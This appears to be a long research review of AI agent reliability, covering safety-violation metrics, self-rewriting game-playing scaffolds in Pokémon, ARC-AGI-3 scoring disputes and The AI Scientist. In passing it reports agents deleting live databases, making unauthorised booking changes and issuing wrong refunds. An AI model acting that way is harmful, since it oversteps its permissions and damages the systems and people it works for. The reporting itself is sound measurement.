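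The newest models in the study were more accurate than their predecessors, but two of them, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were no more reliable on the general-assistant tasks. Part of this gap comes from how the study defines consistency. An agent that goes from always failing a task to sometimes completing it becomes more capable but less consistent. The least accurate agent in the tracker completed 16.7% of tasks, yet it scored 0.80 for consistent outcomes because it usually failed.

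Rabanser and colleagues measured harm separately. They used a judge model to check for broken rules, such as an unauthorised change to a booking, and rate each violation's severity. To calculate the safety score, they multiplied the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtracted the result from one. An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks with an average severity of 0.5 scores 0.98. Newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. However, the most serious violations count only four times as much as the mildest, which greatly understates the difference between a slightly wrong refund and a deleted database. That difference matters because, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes, most agent failures are benign but a few are catastrophic.

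More recent evidence comes from simple questions rather than agent tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on questions such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote four versions of each question and asked each version six times. From the answers, they calculated how often a model would be right on one attempt, on all four attempts at the same version, and on all 16 if it tried every version four times.

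| Model | One attempt | Four attempts, same version | All 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 80.7% | 49.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's errors are nearly all repeatable, since its score hardly falls when it has to answer the same version four times. But a user would struggle to predict them, because a model that fails one version usually succeeds on the other three.

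These results also show that reliability does not always lag behind. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the rate of failure on a single attempt fell by about a third, from 3.2% to 2.2%, while the rate of failure on at least one of 16 attempts more than halved, from 16.6% to 7.6%. Between the two Claude models, both rates fell by roughly half. The agent study included no model from either of these generations, so it remains unclear whether these models are also more consistent when they act in live systems.

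### The comparison with people

A common reply to stories like these is that people delete databases too. The PocketOS token would have worked just as well for a careless employee, and The Daily WTF warned against leaving such a key where "some junior developer or bumbling AI agent" could find it. People also make mistakes on easy tasks. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, while the best models scored higher across all versions.

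Abdelwahab argues that agents are nevertheless more dangerous than people in some ways. He says a person understands the difference between live and staging systems and stops to ask for help after a mistake, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. This is plausible, but he gives no figures for people or agents.

Existing counts don't show whether agents do more damage than people would. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. To turn such a count into a rate, we would need to know how many tasks agents performed that could have caused similar damage. We would also need the same figures for people doing similar work with the same permissions and safeguards, as well as the size of each loss and the recovery time. News reports are a poor source for this because a deletion by an AI agent is more newsworthy than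 one by an employee.

Companies could collect the data from their own logs if the logs distinguish agents from people. Railway's system treated the PocketOS agent's command like any other with a valid token. Researchers could also give engineers and agents the same maintenance tasks on realistic copies of live systems. Such a trial would have to be large because serious errors are rare. To show with 95% confidence that an agent deletes live data in fewer than one task in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 independent tasks with no deletions.

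The comparison would also have to account for how much work agents do. An agent that wrongly deletes data half as often per task as a person, but does ten times as many tasks, would still cause five times as many deletions.

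## Playing Pokémon with a scaffold that rewrites itself

Mistakes in a video game waste time but do no other harm, so developers can let an agent play for weeks and see whether it recovers from its own errors. Since early 2025, several developers have used Pokémon, a series of role-playing games in which the player explores a fictional region, catches creatures and trains them to fight. The player usually has to beat the leaders of eight "gyms", each of whom awards a badge, before facing the final opponents. A person needs about 25 hours to finish the game.

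The game tests memory because information often becomes useful long after the player first sees it. Early in Pokémon FireRed, for example, a shop clerk hands over a parcel that the player must carry back to a professor in another town. The game also tests planning because the player has to train a team for opponents who are still hours away. A wrong belief about where to go next can delay everything that follows. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with coding and mathematics tests, where one wrong answer does not affect the next question. It reports that Claude models followed false notes for long stretches, Gemini models switched back and forth between conflicting goals, and GPT models stuck to poor plans for hours or days.

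Early agents got stuck. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet played Pokémon Red on a livestream for more than a month without finishing, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI has been continously playing Pokémon Red for over a month*. Poor note-taking was one cause of slow progress. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze relays Anthropic's comparison of two other models after 14,000 steps. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was still in the second town and had written 31 files of notes, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. Claude Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten organised files, one of which listed lessons from its own failures.

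### Gemini Plays Pokémon

In May 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in Gemini Plays Pokémon, a livestreamed project by Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no ties to Google. According to his information page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the scaffold gave the model the player's position, team and surroundings from the game's memory, drew a grid over each screenshot and kept a text map that filled in as the agent explored. Two other copies of Gemini planned routes and solved boulder-pushing puzzles, and a third criticised the agent's play every 25 turns and suggested what to do next.

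The extra information gave the agent much of what a person would get by looking at the screen. According to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Zhang removed all images in one part of the game and the agent played about as well without them. According to the same report, when a long history pushed the model's input well beyond 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the agent tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans.

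Zhang also changed the scaffold during the first run. He described most of his changes as general improvements to the agent's reasoning, but he gave one specific hint, that the agent had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. GamesRadar's *Google AI is worse at Pokemon than I was* reports that the first run took 813 hours and the second 406.5. Zhang started the second run with all his improvements in place and planned not to intervene. Those improvements probably explain much of the difference, though a newer version of the model may also have helped.

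For the next game, Zhang removed the specialist agents he had written and gave Gemini general tools for defining its own agents, running code and editing a notepad (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Continual Harness*). With these tools, Gemini finished Yellow Legacy, a fan-made version of Pokémon Yellow, on hard mode in August 2025. Zhang still revised the main prompt and the built-in tools himself after watching the agent play.

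The hardest part was the Elite Four, four strong opponents who come before the final champion. The agent fought each of them between 18 and 20 times and beat the champion on its fourth attempt. Between fights, it kept rewriting the instructions of its battle adviser. It made them longer, then shorter, and finally turned them into a main adviser that consulted five separate checks. Karten and colleagues counted these edits and measured their complexity, but they did not measure whether each edit raised the chance of winning. Without a comparison run, we can't tell how much the rewriting contributed to the victory.

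One of the agent's own tools also caused a long delay. The agent was trying to fly to a power plant and wrote a tool to scroll through the menu of destinations, along with a note to itself to trust the tool's output. To run the tool, it had to enter "tool" in the field for button presses, but it entered "Down". The scaffold pressed Down and ignored the tool, while the agent believed the tool was working. It made the same faulty call 842 times. After 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours, it noticed that the menu had returned to its starting point without listing the power plant, and it set off on foot.

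Gemini finished a third game, Pokémon Crystal, in November 2025 without losing an end-game battle. Zhang also compared two models on Crystal with the same scaffold, and Gemini 3 Pro reached similar early milestones in about half as many turns as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much of the difference arose in a lighthouse where the way forward leads through a pit in the floor. Gemini 3 Pro first treated the pits as dangerous but stepped into one after ruling out safer options. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept its wrong assumptions and needed 16,403 turns to get the next badge.

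### How Continual Harness works

Continual Harness, which Zhang published in May 2026 with researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind, automates the revisions he had been making by hand. The agent starts each run with a general prompt, a few basic tools, the current screen image, a text map and the console's eight buttons. Software generates the map from the game's memory as a grid of characters, in which a dot is a walkable tile, # is a wall and N is a person. The map covers the visible area and a narrow margin around it, and contains no walkthrough, list of objectives or suggested route. It does compensate for the model's weak spatial reasoning, so an agent that starts "from scratch" in this experiment still gets more information than the screen image provides.

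At regular intervals, the model playing the game takes on a second role as the refiner. It reads the most recent stretch of play and looks for signs of failure, such as walking in circles, failed tool calls, stalled objectives and places the agent should have explored but didn't. It then makes four passes over the scaffold.

Suppose the agent has spent an hour lost in a cave. In the first pass, the refiner rewrites the main prompt and might add an instruction to check the text map before walking. In the second, it edits the sub-agents, which are copies of the model with narrower instructions. It could create one for navigating caves and delete another that has never been useful. In the third, it turns action sequences that worked into reusable skills, perhaps a small route-finding program, and repairs code that has crashed. In the last, it updates the memory, for instance by recording where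 the exit is and lowering the priority of notes about places the agent has left.

The agent then continues from the same spot in the cave with the new scaffold. Many earlier methods for improving prompts automatically run a whole episode, edit the prompt and restart. Restarting works poorly if the failures occur dozens of hours into a game, and it is often impossible on live systems. But without a restart, a bad edit affects everything the agent does until the refiner notices it.

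Continual Harness changes prompts, sub-agents, skills and memory. It leaves the rest of the scaffold's code alone, unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, and it does not alter the refiner's own procedure. The model stays frozen in the main experiments.

### Results on Pokémon Emerald

Karten and colleagues ran three Gemini models on Pokémon Emerald for 24 hours at a time, with at least three runs in each condition. They counted how many of 31 milestones each agent reached and how much its model calls cost. The last milestone is the third gym, so an agent that scores 100% is still far from finishing the game. The table gives median results.

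| Model | Minimal scaffold | Continual Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% for $215 | 100% for $130 |
| Gemini Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42 (best variant) |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 3–13% at similar or higher cost |

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the self-rewriting scaffold cut the cost by about 40%, while completion differed by less than one milestone. Both agents had the same 24 hours, so extra playing time does not explain the result. Much of the saving came from better navigation. At first, the agent's best navigation skills found routes almost 50% longer than the shortest possible ones, but the difference soon fell below 10%. A route-finding program can also send a series of button presses at once, whereas the agent with the minimal scaffold had to call the model for each press.

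Results for Flash varied widely between runs. Its best variant started with the scaffold from an earlier successful run but gained only three points and cost $12 more.

The agents never called most of the skills they had written and seldom looked up their stored memories. Most of the benefit came from a small set of frequently used skills, which the refiner repaired when they failed.

A scaffold built by experts was still more efficient. It included a route finder, a chart of which types of Pokémon beat which, a damage calculator and a list of objectives. Continual Harness closed more than half the gap between the minimal scaffold and this one, measured by the button presses needed to reach each milestone. The remaining gap was mainly in gyms, where agents have to follow long dialogues, and in battles that require a strategy over several turns.

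It is less clear whether refinement keeps helping from one run to the next. Karten and colleagues write that on Pokémon Red, an agent that inherited a scaffold and kept refining it was more efficient at every milestone than one starting from scratch. But in an appendix, they describe the inherited version falling behind even the minimal scaffold. The agent had largely replaced its inherited sub-agents, which received only about 6% of its sub-agent calls, with new ones it had not yet debugged. If the appendix is right, an agent can lose earlier gains by continuing to modify itself.

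### Training the model during play

Karten and colleagues also used the system to train Gemma 4, a Google model whose weights anyone can download. They first trained it on records of Gemini playing with Continual Harness, but it still made no meaningful progress in the game. They then let it play Pokémon Red for 256 steps at a time while the scaffold continued to change. After each round, one Gemini model scored the steps, and Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied better responses for the low-scoring stretches. Gemma trained on these corrections and continued from the same point in the game.

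In the five runs that the paper plots, Gemma advanced through the game over successive rounds, whether it started at the beginning or partway through. The untrained model made no progress. However, the plot includes only runs that advanced, and because each round starts where the last one ended, an agent can advance without playing any better. Gemma's gameplay scores rose and fell from round to round. A stronger test would compare early and late versions of the model from the same saved game.

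This loop is also only partly self-improvement, since a stronger model provides the corrections. Karten and colleagues found that the open models they tried, with up to 31 billion parameters, could not yet both provide the corrections and learn from them.

### Why self-refinement can harm weak models

Flash-Lite reached about six of Emerald's 31 milestones with the minimal scaffold, but between one and four with Continual Harness. Karten and colleagues conclude that an agent below a "capability floor" can't benefit from refining itself, because the model has to use the scaffold's components properly.

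A weak model could fail as the refiner by misreading why the agent is stuck and writing bad advice or broken code. It could also fail as the player because it can't handle a longer prompt and more tools, even if they are good. Since Flash-Lite filled both roles, the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

There is some evidence that bad notes alone can do serious harm. In an early trial of qingze's own scaffold, a small model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes, then acted on that note rather than the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until qingze gave up on the run. Weak models can benefit from a scaffold written by people. In an experiment by Karten, Grigsby and colleagues limited to Pokémon battles, a ready-made scaffold that searches through possible moves raised the small model Gemma 3 1B's estimated chance of beating a random opponent from 29% to 53%. That scaffold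 does part of the work of choosing moves, so the comparison with Flash-Lite is only suggestive. A direct test would have a strong model refine the scaffold for a weak player, and a weak model refine it for a strong player.

Self-improvement can also make a somewhat larger model perform worse. In *GameBoyWorlds*, Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) let Gemma 4 31B explore one game in a series and then tested it on short tasks, including some in another game from the same series. Two of the three methods they tried made the agent worse: training a simulator to predict the next screen, and letting the agent practise tasks it had invented and judged itself. The third method searched for surprising moments during exploration and had a model write a guide based on them. The guides increased the number of completed tasks by 22% on some games but reduced it by 30% in the worst case.

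### Claude Fable 5 and memorised games

By early 2026, models from Google and OpenAI had finished several Pokémon games with elaborate scaffolds. In June, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished FireRed from raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or other information from the game. Earlier Claude models had struggled with it even with extra tools. Anthropic did not publish the scaffold, the cost or the number of attempts.

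In July, qingze tried to replicate the result with a scaffold of about 800 lines of code. On each turn, the model received one screenshot and its own notes, and could press buttons or rewrite the notes. After every 20 turns, a summary written by the model replaced the history. The game kept running while the model was thinking, and all the game's text was in Chinese because qingze used a fan translation. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40, and the run ended at its limit of 2,000 turns.

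This single run supports Anthropic's claim that the model can play from screenshots, but it covers only the first of eight badges. From its pace, qingze estimated that a complete game would take tens of thousands of turns and cost more than a thousand dollars.

The logs also show that Fable 5 started with knowledge of the game. At turn 78, it wrote in its notes that it would have to fetch "Oak's Parcel" from a shop in Viridian City and take it back to the professor. It did not receive the parcel until turn 219. Later, the model recognised a minor opponent by his opening line and tried to recall his team. The prompt included an instruction not to rely on memory of Pokémon games, but an instruction cannot remove what a model learned in training.

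In *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze tested how much this knowledge helped by running the same model and scaffold on Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, a fan-made game that the model was unlikely to have knowledge of. The game's Chinese translation appeared in January 2026, and qingze knew of no walkthrough for it. Both runs lasted 2,000 turns.

| | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, as human playing time | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
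| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Tokens written by the model | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Repeated screens | 8% | 11% |

By these figures, an hour's worth of human progress cost roughly four to seven times as much in the unfamiliar game. The model learned some things by playing. It worked out which water it could cross, and after losing to another recruit, it wrote a new battle plan, trained its team and won the rematch. But it had trouble building a map from what it saw. At turn 456, it stood in front of a building that looked like a Pokémon Center, where players heal their teams, and walked on. A later quest sent it to the Pokémon Center on that island, but at turn 1,968 it was still guessing where the building was.

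Memory may not explain the whole difference. There was only one run of each game, and the fan-made game begins in a warehouse that is harder to navigate than FireRed's opening town. The fan-made game also reuses some of FireRed's maps, so it isn't entirely new to the model. A fairer comparison, which qingze plans to run, would keep FireRed's graphics and rules but rearrange its geography.

Ashok and colleagues found a similar gap in knowledge. Leading models answered questions about Pokémon Red almost perfectly, but answered fewer than 30% correctly when asked how to progress in two little-documented fan-made games. An agent with a memory and several levels of planning did not even obtain its first Pokémon in either game.

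Agents also failed for reasons other than lack of knowledge. The best model tested completed 49.3% of 500 short tasks, such as unlocking a door or walking to a particular floor, taken from ten commercial games. It often misjudged positions on the screen or pressed a button at the wrong moment. The commercial models tested were Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, all smaller and cheaper than their makers' best, so stronger models may do better. Games that agents cannot have memorised, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, test more directly whether an agent can learn while it plays.

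### Separating the model from the scaffold

Comparisons between companies' Pokémon runs often fail to separate the model's ability from the scaffold's help. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon* explains that Gemini's scaffold supplied more detailed labels and a text map. At one point in 2025, Gemini appeared to be far ahead with this help, having used about 68,000 actions to Claude's roughly 215,000. The counts are also hard to compare, because projects define "steps", "actions" and "turns" differently.

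The PokéAgent Challenge, a competition held in the second half of 2025, was designed to make such comparisons possible. Its organisers describe every system by its tools, its memory, what information it receives about the game, how it gets feedback on its actions and whether its model was trained for the task. In the role-playing track, all agents play Emerald from the start to the first gym, with the game running while they choose their actions, and have to reach the same 15 milestones.

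The organisers could then test different models in the same scaffold. In their own scaffold, Gemini 3 Flash reached every milestone in about 2 hours 24 minutes on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did too, but took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes per run. An average person took 1 hour 22 minutes. The organisers also put leading models into general coding scaffolds such as Claude Code, where the agents lost track of how far they had got. Models without any scaffold made essentially no progress.

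That last result depended on the models and conditions of the time. In Karten, Zhang and colleagues' experiment a few months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% of a longer list of Emerald milestones with the minimal scaffold, although it had a text map and 24 hours to play.

Because the clock keeps running, the challenge measures speed as well as good decisions. The winning team, Heatz, finished in 40 minutes and 13 seconds with 1,608 actions. Another team, Deepest, needed only 649 actions but took more than two hours, because its agent called a language model to decide what to do. Heatz used a language model beforehand to divide the route into smaller goals and write a script for each. The team then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved those networks through trial and error, so its agent did not have to wait for a language model at every step.

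The scaffold's effect depends on the model, so its share of the credit is not fixed, even when the comparison is fair. Continual Harness made Gemini 3.1 Pro cheaper to run but reduced Flash-Lite's progress by at least a third. Developers who switch models therefore need to test the new model with both the old scaffold and a minimal one.

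## Learning unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3

Testing whether an agent can learn a game by playing it requires games that are absent from its training data. Pokémon is unsuitable because Claude Fable 5 already had information about Oak's Parcel, an item in the game, before receiving it. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, made 135 new games for ARC-AGI-3, a test it released in March 2026. The best model at the time scored 0.5%. In November a model scored 100%, but the same model scored only 70% in a scaffold that preserved less of its thinking between moves.

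### Games without instructions

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys and can also undo a move or click on a cell, but gets no explanation of what the keys do or how to win. The games are turn-based, so thinking slowly is not a disadvantage.

According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an in-house studio designed the games. The designers relied only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals, and left out words, numbers and familiar pictures. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. To keep the games distinct, the designers considered two games too similar if a single program that solved both was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions.

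Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people finished each one. A typical person would not finish them all.

Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses 55 hidden games to test companies' models and another 55 for an open competition. The hidden games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones, which limits how much developers can gain by practising on the public games. Official scores exclude the public games because a program that replays a person's recorded moves gets 100% on them.

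### How the score works

The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people took. For each level, ARC Prize uses the median action count among people who completed it as the baseline, *h*. An agent that completes the level in *a* actions, where *a* is at least *h*, scores (*h*/*a*)².

If the baseline is 24 actions, an agent that takes 32 scores (24/32)², or about 56%, and one that takes 48, twice the baseline, scores 25%. Squaring penalises agents that try moves at random until something works. ARC Prize also stops an agent that reaches five times the human median, when completing the level would score only 4%.

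Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2 and so on, for a total of 15. If the level in the example is the fourth, it adds 0.5625 × 4/15, or 15 points, to the game's score out of 100. An agent that beats the baseline can score up to 115% on a level, which helps make up for slower play on other levels. But an agent that completes only the first four levels gets at most 10/15, or 67%, for the game, however fast it plays. The final score is the average over all games.

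Only moves in the game count as actions. An agent can reason at length between moves, or run code if it has the tools, without lowering its score.

The average person scores well below 100%, partly because the baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI estimated from the records of the public games that the average tester would have scored 48%.

### What the model remembers between moves

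ARC Prize now tests models in two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. They differ in what information from earlier moves they pass on to the model.

In the Standard harness, the model sees the current grid, its past moves and whatever it wrote in its earlier replies, but not the private reasoning it produced before each reply. Suppose a model presses a key, watches a red block slide into a wall and works out that two blocks must touch to open a door. It will have to work out the rule again on the next move unless it writes the rule in its reply. A written rule can still be lost in a long game, because the version that OpenAI examined in July dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

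The Provider Adapter uses the memory features each company built for its own models. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning from move to move, in a form ARC Prize cannot read. It also uses compaction, which condenses a long history instead of cutting off its beginning.

ARC Prize added this second condition after OpenAI objected to the first. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the hidden games because it was trying to work out the game from scratch on every move. When OpenAI ran the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model also wrote only about a sixth as much text, since it no longer had to repeat its earlier thinking.

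### From under 1% to 100%

The table shows scores on the hidden games. The figures come from the technical report, ARC Prize's *Results*, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the results the foundation announced in December.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
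| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

News reports often compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW points out that these scores come from different conditions and admits to having made the same comparison. Within the Standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, which is still a very large gain. The March scores are slightly less comparable because ARC Prize later reworded the prompt to invite models more explicitly to write notes for themselves, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

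The condition also changes which model leads. Claude Fable 5.2 is 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in the Standard harness but about two points behind it with the Provider Adapter. Many smaller models still do badly. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, was released in October and scored 2.8%.

It is unclear which part of the Provider Adapter helps most. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives scores at six levels of reasoning effort, three of which appear below.

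| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Provider Adapter raised the model's score by more than 60 points even with reasoning effort set to "none", when the model should have little private reasoning to preserve. At that setting, compaction or some other difference between the two interfaces may therefore matter more than retained reasoning. Oddly, Astra also did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model that doesn't reason privately does more of its thinking in its replies, which the harness keeps. Testing each setting separately would help explain both results.

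It is also unclear from the ARC-AGI-3 scores alone how much of the improvement comes from practice on similar games. Keeping the test games hidden prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but a company could still train it on thousands of similar ones. The technical report argues that models were probably trained, perhaps by accident, on puzzles like the static ones in the two earlier ARC-AGI tests. Google's Gemini 3 used those puzzles' colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it.

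### Purpose-built scaffolds and the open competition

Other developers raised scores by building scaffolds specifically for these games. With NVIDIA's AVO scaffold, Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the public games. SnipVote's *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch story, describes the scaffold as a supervisor with managed memory and compares this result with the 30% the model scored on its own. The comparison probably overstates the scaffold's effect, because 30% is the model's official score on the hidden games, which are harder.

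Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one such scaffold, Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model write the game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan moves. It scored 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. However, the team used the stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, so a user should expect a lower score from one attempt.

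High scores on public games may not carry over to new ones. While preparing the test, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general scaffolds, gave them access to only three of the public games, and then tried the scaffolds on the rest. With a scaffold from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

The open competition tests purpose-built systems on hidden games. Entries must run without internet access on limited hardware, which rules out the leading companies' models. ARC Prize awarded a mid-year prize to Tufa Labs for a small open model that plays by writing and running code. Tufa Labs also came first in the final ranking in December with 72.56%, according to Faisal. The $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed because it requires a score of 100%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*.

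An entry by Frieder (2026), described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, which is separate from the final ranking. Frieder compressed an open model with 176 billion parameters to fit on a single graphics card, and the agents had nine hours to play. They tried a few moves at a time to test their ideas about the rules. They recorded confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files, so they kept this knowledge when the model's history became too long. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, and attributes the score to many small design choices rather than any single one.

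### How Astra played

In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra developed a compact notation for recording the state of a game and its next several moves. In a game with mechanisms of different colours that extend and retract, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. Other notes listed the coordinates of each control, or the player's position and direction. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra in July.

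ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a scaffold with a sandbox where the model could write and run code. Astra built a new set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, added another for combat when it learned how fighting worked, and wrote a third to predict the movements of patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened, so the agent could notice when it had misunderstood a rule. ARC Prize treats these results as the work of the model and its tools together, because the people it tested could not run code.

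With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. Once the leading models understood a game's rules, they usually played about as efficiently as people or better. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected agents to need much more trial and error than people, even in games the agents solved.

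The comparison partly reflects how people and the agent played. ARC Prize paid people a bonus for each game they finished, so they had little reason to avoid an extra key press. It also asked them to stop after about 20 minutes. The agent could reason extensively before each move. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

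### Why this is not self-improvement

Astra learned during each game. It used rules from early levels to solve later ones, and its tools became more capable as it discovered more of the game. But its notes and tools applied only to that game, and the model's weights did not change, so Astra started the next game no better than before.

Astra would be improving itself if it kept its tools and they helped it with new games. Researchers could test this by letting one agent keep everything it wrote in 20 games, then comparing it on new games with an agent that starts with nothing and has the same budget. The program that predicts patrols would probably be useless elsewhere, because the designers made the games so different, but a general route finder or a program for reading the grid might save some work. Since Astra already scores almost 100% with the Provider Adapter, any benefit would have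 to be lower costs or fewer actions.

### Which condition is fairer

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a way to compare all models through the same simple interface. The model gets all the information it needs to solve the game and must decide what to write down. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and believes that a future system of this kind should be able to play under these conditions. The Standard harness also lets researchers read everything the model carries forward, whereas the Provider Adapter hides part of it.

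However, the same interface can disadvantage some models more than others. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in its products. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features already in Claude's interface. Chollet responded that general-purpose settings are fair if they are open to all customers and the company did not develop them for this test. He still ruled out scaffolds that contain knowledge of the benchmark. He acknowledged that different settings make companies harder to compare, but accepted this if testers report the settings and costs clearly.

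The Provider Adapter is the better condition for comparing agents with people because it lets a model keep its reasoning between moves, as human players do. It is also cheaper and closer to how customers use the models. On the games that GPT-6.2 Astra solved in both conditions at the same effort level, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast. The Standard harness is a narrower test of how well a model plays when it can rely only on its own written notes. Even Astra scores 30 points lower under that restriction.

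### Closed games and open-ended work

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone but did not claim that the model has general intelligence. It had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same state always has the same result. ARC Prize writes that the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

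The player also gets a signal when it finishes a level. An agent filing an expense claim gets no such signal, and the rules may change while it works, as they did in some OSWorld 2.0 tasks. In scientific research, a person or agent may have to decide which problem is worth solving and what would count as a solution. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement. According to Faisal, it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones.

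## Automating machine-learning research: The AI Scientist and the tests that followed

Most attempts to automate a whole research project have been in machine learning, because an agent can write the code, train a small model, read the results and draft a paper entirely on a computer. The harder parts are choosing a question, noticing that an experiment doesn't answer it, and deciding what to do when an idea fails. None of the systems in this section changes itself, but they matter to self-improvement because an agent that could do this research unaided could also work on its successor.

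### How The AI Scientist writes a paper

The Tokyo company Sakana AI and several academic partners spent about a year and a half developing The AI Scientist, a system that carries out every stage of a machine-learning study. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes two versions. One starts from working code that people supply, while the other writes its code from scratch and produced the papers that went to peer review.

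The user names a research area, and the system proposes ideas, each with a title, a reason it would be interesting and a plan for experiments. It searches a database of scientific papers and discards any idea that closely resembles published work.

A language model writes an experiment plan and a program to carry it out, and the system runs the program. If the program crashes, the system records the error and may try to repair it later. If the program works, the system draws charts of the results, and a model that can read images checks them for faults such as missing labels. The system develops several programs in parallel and usually extends the most promising ones.

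This search has four stages, and the best program from one stage becomes the starting point for the next. In one run, the system tested whether a model would rely less on misleading clues if some of its weights learned more slowly. It first built a set of handwritten digits in which colour was the misleading clue. It then tuned the method's settings, added photographs of faces and birds, and finally varied parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

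The system writes the paper by filling in a standard conference template from its notes and charts, and it searches the literature again for work to cite. Finally, a model called the Automated Reviewer writes five reviews and combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

Lu and colleagues compared the Automated Reviewer's decisions with those of real conferences. On papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in its training data, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones) was 66%. Human reviewers scored the same in an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, where two committees judged the same papers.

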